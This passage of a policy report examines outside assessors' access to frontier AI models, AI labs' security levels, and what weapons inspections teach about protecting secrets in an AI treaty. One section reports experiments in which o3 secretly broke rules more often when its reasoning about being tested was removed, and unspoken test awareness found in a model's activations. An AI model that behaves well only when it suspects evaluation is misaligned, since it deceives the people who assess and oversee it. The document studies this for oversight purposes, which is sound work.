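Charnock and colleagues think companies could safely offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside assessor that had tried white-box methods, the kind AL3 allows, on a model whose weights were secret. They expect safeguards from other industries can deal with most of the risks. That is plausible for documents and accounts, but such safeguards would do less to stop an assessor from remembering a training method.

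Access also includes how long assessors have with a system. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, 20 working days is suitable for most evaluations. In 2025, two outside assessors had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short visit exposes less of the system, but it leaves assessors little time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

### Why assessors want to look inside

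Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that questioning a model from outside is no longer enough for some purposes. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is concerned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it would pass and might then behave badly in use.

In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate at which it secretly broke rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So suspecting a test changed o3's behaviour, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers measured it.

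A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the text. An assessor who read only the text would have missed most of the awareness.

Apollo therefore wants assessors to have access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect this behaviour, as well as to fine-tuning and to versions with fewer safeguards. Where a developer can suppress a model's awareness of testing, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo stands to gain from this conclusion, because deeper access would help its own work. But some of its best evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own model, and no one could have run either experiment just by putting questions to the model and reading its answers.

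An assessor could do all of this without taking the weights away, because the developer could run the model on its own machines and let the assessor read or adjust the activations there. Apollo suggests protected, isolated environments for such work but leaves the technical details to future research, including work on sealed testing. Until someone builds these environments, better tests will expose more of the model's design.

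### Which kinds of access carry most risk

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access would help someone cause eight kinds of harm. They used three online workshops between October and December 2025 to help draw up the ratings, and consulted 39 experts in all, including AI developers, assessors and security specialists. Google sponsored the project. A "high" rating means the access is a main way of causing the harm, and that the harm would be much harder to cause without it. The table lists the harms they rate high.

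| What an assessor can reach | Harms that the access makes much easier |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Getting around safeguards |
| Internal workings, read only | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Internal workings, with power to change them | Altering the model; getting around safeguards; use as a weapon; access that persists |
| Settings and standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
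| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that persists |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that persists |

The paper concludes that the power to change a model carries the most risk, which fits the four high ratings that power receives. It counts question-and-answer access and test results among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk. Access to settings looks safer than either, since it has no high ratings.

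The ratings don't measure how bad a harm would be. Theft of the weights and accidental exposure of test results can both be rated "high", although the theft is permanent and the exposure may be trivial. The ratings also don't distinguish an assessor who fine-tunes a spare copy from one who can change the model that the public uses. A company can delete the spare copy afterwards, which removes most of the danger of sabotage.

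Google might one day have to grant such access, so it could benefit from a report that made access look dangerous. But the experts also included assessors, who have the opposite interest, and the report recommends making access secure rather than reducing it. The report describes its ratings as indicative. They cover only independent assessors, not government regulators, so they are a poor guide to the risks of inspectors from a rival state.

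### How well companies protect themselves

How much an inspector adds to the danger depends on how safe the secrets were before. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
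- **SL4:** most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, chiefly those of leading states.
- **SL5:** most of the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

RAND's report covers 38 ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. RAND's later work on algorithmic secrets uses a separate scale, also with five levels, because measures that protect a file don't necessarily protect an idea.

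*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 in mid-2026. This is an outsider's estimate, since the companies don't publish ratings. Some of Anthropic's measures are closer to SL4. The essay's evidence includes the Mythos Preview leak and two other lapses at Anthropic in March 2026, in which the company accidentally revealed details of that model and the source code of one of its products. SL5 is further off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for data centres at that level, reached its first revision only in 2026.

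At SL3, a company should be able to stop an ordinary employee from stealing its weights, and an independent assessor with similar access poses a similar threat. An inspector working for a rival state can draw on that state's hackers and equipment, which is more than SL3 can handle. But a state that capable may be able to steal the weights without sending an inspector. Admitting inspectors therefore adds less risk at SL3 than at SL5, where using an inspector might be the easiest way to steal the weights.

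The essay recommends stronger protection for models that companies use only internally, including versions without safeguards. Assessors need those versions even at AL1, so stricter security would slow their work unless companies planned for it. Assessors would also have to improve their own defences. If a company at SL4 sends its test results to an assessor at SL2, a thief could steal those results by getting past only the assessor's SL2 defences.

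## How weapons inspections have protected secrets

For more than sixty years, weapons inspectors have visited sites whose owners had legitimate secrets to protect. A chemical plant may use recipes that competitors would pay for, and a missile base holds warheads whose designs states do not show each other. Negotiators usually protected such secrets by agreeing in advance what inspectors could see, and sometimes by putting an instrument between the inspector and the secret.

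### Managed access at a chemical site

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that about 100 international inspectors based in The Hague check compliance with it. The inspectors make routine visits to declared plants. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member state that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection at any facility, declared or not. The host must let the inspectors in, but under what the treaty calls managed access, it negotiates with them over how much they see in each part of the site.

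Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the timetable for a challenge inspection starts when the inspection team reaches an agreed point of entry, such as an airport.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
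| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the accusing state drew around the site, or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary, watches the exits and may take air and soil samples |
| 108 hours | The team gets inside |

The inspection then lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The host has to move faster at most declared plants, where it must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours and let the team in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

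Inside the site, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a banned or controlled chemical, so that the laboratory doesn't learn what else the sample contains. It can also make the inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings instead of searching them all. In exceptional cases, it may let only one inspector into part of the site.

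In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors can't force their way in, but they must report how much access and cooperation they received, so a host that hides too much will have that on record.

Inspectors also may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host sees a draft of the report and can ask that confidential details not leave the organisation. Citizens of the accusing and accused states may not serve on the team, but the accusing state may send an observer. The observer goes only where the host allows, but hears the team's findings and can talk to an embassy throughout the inspection.

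These rules have rarely been tested against a host determined to cheat. As of 2020, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the procedure "uncharted territory". Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't use the procedure when the suspected violator has a powerful protector.

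The timetable would also be far too slow for AI. The host can take five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. In that time, staff could send a two-terabyte model out of the building 27 times over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second, and they could erase the original in much less time. The exit checks wouldn't help much, because they exempt private cars and people on foot, so an employee could walk past the inspectors with the model on a drive.

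### Agreed measuring points in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The system in its model agreement, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, resembles bookkeeping. The state divides its facilities into areas and records the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. If an area starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15, it should contain 105. If inspectors find only 103, the state has to explain the missing 2 kilograms.

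Inspectors can check such accounts without seeing a whole plant. On routine visits, they may only read the records and go to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on beforehand. If one step of the process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special area around it. The inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area without watching the step itself.

Under its rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must protect commercial secrets, and may pass details only to its governing board and to staff who need them for their work. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. The state may send escorts with the inspectors as long as the escorts don't delay them.

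A state also has a say in who inspects it. The agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later, but repeated refusals go to the board. Such vetting would give limited protection against spies. In the earlier hypothetical example of ten inspectors, vetting that halved each one's chance of being a spy would only cut the chance of at least one spy from 65% to 40%. A state that planned to cheat could also use its right of refusal to keep out the most experienced inspectors.

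This system's main weakness was its focus on what states had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite them. In 1997 the IAEA board approved an additional agreement, which requires states that accept it to declare more and gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activity. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger version, though violations could have gone undetected.

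Inspectors could account for computing in a similar way. A hall with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours to account for each day, and inspectors could check that the declared jobs add up to that total without reading any of them. This wouldn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas plutonium taken from a store is missing afterwards.

### Telling two missiles apart

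The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The larger SS-25, with a range of 10,500 kilometres, remained legal, and the Soviet Union planned to station it at former SS-20 bases. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

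The negotiators found that inspectors could identify each missile from outside by its pattern of neutrons, which differed because the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the test. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and took reference readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed. At later inspections, the team measured each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data.

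A missile passed if its neutron reading was within 50% of the reference; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The margin could be this wide because three similar warheads would give off about three times as many neutrons as one, which is 200% above the reference. After the measurements, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened. At a base with ten canisters, one of them hiding an SS-20, this check alone would expose the cheating only one time in ten, so the inspections relied mainly on the detector.

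The detector protected the warheads' design by measuring very little, and it was simple enough for the other side to check. Under the later START treaty, inspectors had to give the host one of each item of their equipment to examine or buy before they first used it, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. The same type of detector stayed in use for decades. Sandia Lab News, from the American laboratory that designed it, reports that inspectors under START and New START used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

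An AI agreement would benefit from a similarly crude difference between permitted and forbidden activity, but from outside, training a model looks much like using one to answer questions.

### An instrument that both sides can trust

A future treaty might limit warheads themselves, including those in storage. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes that past treaties concentrated on the missiles and bombers that carry them. Inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead, and a rough neutron count wouldn't be enough. A detailed gamma-ray measurement might be enough, but it could also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or uranium inside.

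An information barrier is a device that processes a detailed measurement but shows only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways to build one. The device can check a list of properties, such as whether the object contains at least an agreed mass of plutonium, or it can compare the object with a template, which is a stored measurement of a known warhead. A template makes the test faster, but it is itself a secret that someone must store safely.

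The host fears that such a device may contain a hidden transmitter, or that a fault will put the raw data on the screen. The inspector worries about a hidden switch that lets the host turn a fail into a pass. Each side therefore has reason to suspect a device built by the other. The inspector would like to take the device apart after the test, but the host won't allow it because the device may by then contain secret data.

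By 2019, engineers had worked on this problem for almost thirty years without producing a device that both sides would accept. Kütt and Glaser attribute this to the electronics, because a modern processor has billions of transistors and neither side can be sure that the other hasn't tampered with any of them.

They built their own prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has about 4,200 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped every one. Its designers in the 1970s had no reason to hide a weakness that would help someone cheat in a warhead inspection decades later. The prototype sorts gamma rays by energy into twelve groups and adds up the differences from the template:

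$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the number of gamma rays in group $i$ for the inspected object and $T_i$ is the number for the template. If the template has 1,000 gamma rays in a group and the object has 1,100, that group adds 10 to the total. A difference of 10 would add 0.1. The object passes if the total stays below a limit that both sides have negotiated.

A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the old computer performed about as well as a modern detector. But Kütt and Glaser tested it on small laboratory radiation sources, not on warheads. Old processors are also unlikely to solve the problem for AI, because a device that checked a data centre's work would have to handle far more data than twelve totals. Designers of monitoring equipment for AI chips therefore face the same mutual suspicion with much more complicated electronics.

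### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Secret information can't leak from an instrument that never measured it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) used this idea to design a test that compares two warheads without recording what either looks like inside. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

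The test sends a beam of neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubble counts would normally form a picture of the warhead, with fewer bubbles behind its denser parts. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles in the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce.

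Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end with 1,200 bubbles. Behind one part of a genuine warhead, the beam adds 500, so the host preloads that detector with 700. Behind a denser part, it adds 300, so the host preloads 900. If the inspected warhead is identical to the genuine one, every detector ends near 1,200, and the results give the inspector no picture of the warhead. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 620 at the first position, bringing that detector to 1,320. Chance usually moves the count by about 35, so an excess of 120 would stand out.

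A dishonest host could prepare detectors that match the fake. To stop this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector already believes to be real. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the highest chance that a cheat escapes one round of the test:

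$$\frac{1}{n}+\beta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of objects, including the reference, and $\beta$ is the chance that a mismatched object and detector set still pass. With ten objects and $\beta$ at 0.1, a cheat has a 19% chance of escaping detection. If the inspector repeats the test with a fresh random choice, that chance falls below 4%.

The detectors have no electronics, which removes one source of suspicion. The host makes them, but the inspector chooses which to use and can take the others home to examine. If the host rigged five out of ten and the inspector took five away at random, the chance that all the rigged ones stayed behind would be 1 in 252.

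Philippe and colleagues tried the method on blocks of aluminium and steel under a hood. It confirmed an identical arrangement without revealing the pattern, and it detected arrangements that differed significantly. They used only seven detectors and viewed the blocks from one direction, so the experiment demonstrated the principle but showed little about how a full inspection would go.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raised two serious objections to the 2014 design in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The test shows only that objects are alike, so if the reference isn't a real warhead, every object could be the same empty container. Taking the reference from a deployed missile would help, but the inspectors would then have to guard it between inspections.

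The other objection is that a failed test exposes part of the preloaded pattern, although a flat result reveals nothing. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, since a host that cheats risks revealing its own secrets. But an honest host can also reveal secrets if someone places the warhead slightly out of line, because its edges then appear in the result. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up to a picture of the warhead over many tests.

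### Spying through the inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country at any time, and governments lent it many of its experts. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that for three years American intelligence services had hidden agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

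The equipment dated from 1996 and had an innocent purpose, handling pictures from the inspectors' cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An inspected state therefore has to worry about what inspectors install as well as what they see. It also can't rely on the inspectors' honesty, because UNSCOM's leaders couldn't have disclosed an operation they didn't know about.

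The American government disputed parts of the story. Two months before Gellman's report, officials admitted that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). The White House later said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to overthrow the Iraqi government, according to CBS News.

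The press reports came too late to have caused the breakdown in cooperation. In October 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors and objected to flights by American U-2 spy planes. UNSCOM's former deputy head recalled in a United Nations interview that UNSCOM then withdrew its staff for the first time. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, citing an UNSCOM report on Iraqi obstruction as justification. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back, and the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* treats the bombing as the end of the process. Iraq may have suspected the eavesdropping earlier, but it also had other reasons to resist inspections, because it had weapons programmes to conceal and feared the United States.

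The reports did more damage to the inspectors' reputation. The Arms Control Association thought they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Even so, Iraq at first refused to work with UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

Cutting inspectors off from governments would also have drawbacks. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that inspectors need to exchange information with states, for example to ask a supplier where a suspicious machine came from. It distinguished such exchanges from using inspections for separate spying missions. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would depend on national intelligence to find hidden data centres, so governments would have to share information with them freely and receive very little back.

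Iraq is an extreme case because it accepted inspections after losing a war, whereas States A and B would both be free to refuse them. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that the sweeping powers inspectors had in Iraq are unlikely to be a model for other agreements.

### Two negotiations that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it until defectors exposed the work. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American decision to concern about proprietary information.

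According to Daley, negotiators also disagreed about biodefence (military research into protection against germ weapons) and about controls on exports of biological equipment. Better protection for trade secrets would therefore not have been enough to save the protocol. But the technology made secrecy a bigger problem than it was for chemicals. Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector who finds one may need to know a lot about the business to tell which it makes, and can't always find out by testing for a substance on an agreed list.

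Too few inspections can also make an agreement fail. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States demanded seven. The difference mattered because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Suppose there were 100 doubtful tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. Three visits would have a 3% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7% chance. If better instruments ruled out 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, the chances would rise to 15% and 35%. In this example, better instruments would improve the chance of detection more than four extra visits would, without exposing any more Soviet territory.

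Daley says the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Some opponents of a ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents chose assumptions that made it look easy, while supporters stressed the risk of getting caught.

Attitudes to visits had changed by the time of the INF Treaty, which allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year. Both sides used their full quota in the first three years. By then, an international group of scientists had begun testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. The group's work continued for two decades, and negotiators used the results to negotiate a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s. That treaty has never entered into force, but its network of sensors is operating. Daley thinks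 joint experiments of this kind would help with AI but would have to move much faster.

### What carries over to AI

Most of these methods depend on physics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Plutonium gives off radiation whatever its owner does, but a file of model weights has no comparable physical signature, and once encrypted, it looks like any other encrypted file.

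However, software can show an inspector one line of a digital log and withhold the next, whereas an inspector in a factory sees whatever is in view. Software can also record every question the inspector asks and every answer that leaves the site. The table applies the host's rights under the chemical weapons treaty to an inspection of a data centre.

| Right of a host at a chemical site | Possible counterpart in a data centre | Main difficulty |
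|---|---|---|
| Cover equipment | Hide racks that do unrelated work | The forbidden job may be running there |
| Log off computers | None | The computers hold the evidence |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Software that reports only whether a job broke the limit | Both sides must trust the software |
| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings | Let inspectors choose some of the jobs | The host must fix the list of jobs before the choice |
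| Admit a single inspector | Let one inspector read sensitive logs on site | The inspector can remember them |

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if an inspector can ask enough questions. Suppose the software reports whether a training run was larger than a figure the inspector chooses. By halving the range each time, the inspector can narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions. To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix the figure in advance and limit the number of questions. Repeated questions pose a problem similar to the one Marleau and colleagues found with repeated warhead tests, where small errors add up.

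Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, under which an inspection system should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. UNSCOM's arrangements would have failed this test. Daley says it is conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing could meet the requirement against a determined state, and warns that a rival may store data that looks harmless today and analyse it later with better AI.

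Baker is more hopeful, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But one of Baker's conditions is a secure and private way to inspect AI chips, which is the hardest part of the problem. The long search for an acceptable information barrier suggests that developing such a method could take many years. His other condition, that states start with a limited system and expand it, as the strongest nuclear regimes did, looks easier to meet.

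Past treaties offer some guidance on who should do the inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that states inspected each other directly in 95% of cases under two-party treaties, while an international body did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases under treaties with more members. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

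The analysis comes from a two-day research event in April 2026. Its figures describe what states agreed to, not how well the agreements worked or what secrets leaked. International inspectors account for only 4.9% of the two-party cases, or at most four mechanisms. The database covers only agreements that states reached, so it can't show why talks such as those of 1963 failed. It suggests that A and B would probably inspect each other if they followed precedent, even though a neutral team would make it harder for either to plant a spy.

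For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international body that relies mainly on continuous monitoring. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a visit, which would avoid the political problem with challenge inspections, where one state has to accuse another. But false alarms would expose innocent sites to inspectors. A yearly quota of visits, like the one in the INF Treaty, could limit this exposure.

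Such a body would also struggle to keep its staff. International inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against copying this rule because it drives away expertise. A limit like this would also lead more former inspectors to join rival AI companies, taking what they remember with them.

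## Giving foreign inspectors broad access

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggest in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) that the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their leading AI companies and show them almost everything. They call this whole-lab inspection. Most methods developed by weapons inspectors, by contrast, limit what an inspector can see.

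A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the request. A common objection is that nobody yet has monitoring equipment that protects secrets and withstands tampering by a determined state. Choussat and Khoja accept this, but argue that human inspectors could do the monitoring without such equipment.

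The inspectors would work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine hardware by hand. They would also have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of security does. Choussat and Khoja don't list model weights among the things inspectors could read.

States A and B wouldn't need such broad access to enforce only a size limit on training runs. But Choussat and Khoja have more specific rules in mind, such as limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, or on training that adds new skills to an existing model. To enforce such rules, inspectors have to know what a job is for, which they can't learn from an electricity meter.

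The argument for broad access has four premises: a company's existing records show what it is doing, inspectors need only read those records, rivals can steal the company's secrets even without inspections, and inspectors would find any large project hidden elsewhere.

### What company records show

According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and keep logs of experiments and of the jobs they run on their chips, so inspectors would mainly need an account that lets them read these records. Their argument is convincing when a company cheats without its government's help, because a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks leaves traces in schedules, budgets, messages and code. The company would have to falsify all of them consistently.

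But companies built these systems to watch their employees, and in an inspection the company itself is under suspicion. With its government's help, the company could keep a second set of systems or have staff discuss forbidden work only in person. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some of which might help here. For example, researchers could work in secure rooms without personal devices, and employees from several divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way. Scher expects such statements to be useless against a highly competent adversary.

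Inspectors would also have far too much to read. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff who each write 50 messages a day, and an inspector reads one message in ten seconds. Reading all the messages would take 139 hours a day, which is full-time work for 17 inspectors. Code and experiment logs would take much longer, especially where AI systems write them.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors search the records with AI, using either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. A company's own agent would be unreliable because the company could train it to overlook things. An agent supplied by B could read A's secrets faster than any human spy. Scher describes a possible compromise, an automated reviewer that reads all the code but reports only what is relevant to compliance. Inspectors would then have to confirm that it reviewed the right code every time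 and that nobody had tricked it. Whole-lab inspection would therefore need some of the unproven technology that Choussat and Khoja hoped to avoid.

### Reading without control

Inspectors with read-only access cannot alter a model, and Hurel and colleagues considered write access the riskiest kind. A country would therefore have less reason to fear that a rival's inspectors had planted a backdoor. Read-only access is also enough for detecting violations, since inspectors can report what they find and leave the response to governments.

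Read-only access does much less to protect secrets than to keep inspectors from controlling the systems, because an inspector can steal a training method just by reading it. Employees also sometimes paste passwords into messages or code, and an inspector who finds one may gain control after all. The security team's messages would show which weaknesses the company knows about but hasn't fixed.

Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors to those in nuclear power plants and banks, but those inspectors usually work for the country where the plant or bank is. Scher notes, for instance, that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

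Rival states have accepted much less. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could monitor certain former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the site, and sometimes x-ray them, but couldn't enter it, according to a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

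Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But inspectors who read an AI laboratory's code and messages can learn how to train a better model, while counting warheads doesn't reveal how to build one. The nuclear equivalent of whole-lab inspection would have been letting Soviet officials read the internal mail of American weapons laboratories.

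### Secrets that a rival might steal anyway

Choussat and Khoja concede that their plan would make AI companies transparent to a competing nation, but they think this would change little, because the secrets of a country that raced ahead would soon reach its rival anyway. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat. A state can also bribe or threaten employees, break into networks or tamper with hardware before the company receives it.

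One outside estimate puts the leading companies' defences at roughly SL3, which is too weak to stop the most capable states. Scher also expects corporate security to fail against those states.

Rivals may not yet have stolen every secret they could steal, and Scher notes that what states have already taken may lag behind the frontier. A spy may get only fragments, months late, with no chance to ask questions. An inspector with broad access could search the whole archive, see new work the same day and ask an engineer why an approach failed.

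The extra harm from inspection depends on how much would have leaked without it. Suppose a company's secrets are worth $V$ to its country, spies would obtain a share $q$ of that value anyway, and inspectors would expose all of it. The extra loss is then

$$L=(1-q)\,V$$

If $V$ is 100 and spies would get 90% of the value anyway, the country loses only 10 by allowing inspections. If better security cuts the spies' share to 50%, the country loses 50, and at 20% it loses 80. These invented numbers illustrate why this premise gets weaker as companies improve their security.

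Companies have other reasons to make that improvement, and an agreement would give them more. Scher and colleagues want to stop countries outside their proposed treaty from building superintelligence, which would be harder if model weights and training methods leaked. Governments would then be asking companies to guard their secrets against everyone except their main rival. That might be sensible, but inspections would become one of the main ways for secrets to leak.

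The leading side also loses more from equal access. Suppose A's companies know 60 useful methods that B's companies don't, and B's know 20 that A's don't. If each side's spies obtain half of the other's methods, A's net advantage falls from 40 to 20. If inspectors obtain them all, it falls to zero, and A has given up three times as many secrets as B even though both sides granted the same access.

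Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If better methods accounted for that whole gap, learning them would help China as much as having 73% more chips.

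This probably overstates the effect, because part of the gap comes from chips. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to China. But a country with few chips has a lot to gain from methods that use them more efficiently.

During a slowdown, B couldn't easily use what it had learned, because A's inspectors would be watching B's companies. But if the agreement collapsed, B would re-enter the race with A's methods. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the costs of their treaty, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. A government that doubts the race would be worse has good reason to refuse.

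### Projects outside the inspected companies

Choussat and Khoja would have the main chip makers hand over their production and sales records to help find hidden projects. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips each side had declared, and also check satellite images and electricity data. This approach seems reasonable for large projects that use new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

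Small projects are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Research can need even fewer chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem in enforcing limits on research. Whole-lab inspection might therefore drive forbidden research from inspected companies to places that nobody inspects.

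The hidden researchers would still need more chips to find out which of their ideas are useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Scher suggests that inspectors check the code of large declared training runs for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret team couldn't easily use a declared data centre to scale up its discoveries.

Skilled people are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If fifty of the best left for undisclosed jobs, inspectors inside the companies would probably notice. This is an advantage over counting chips, but it will shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

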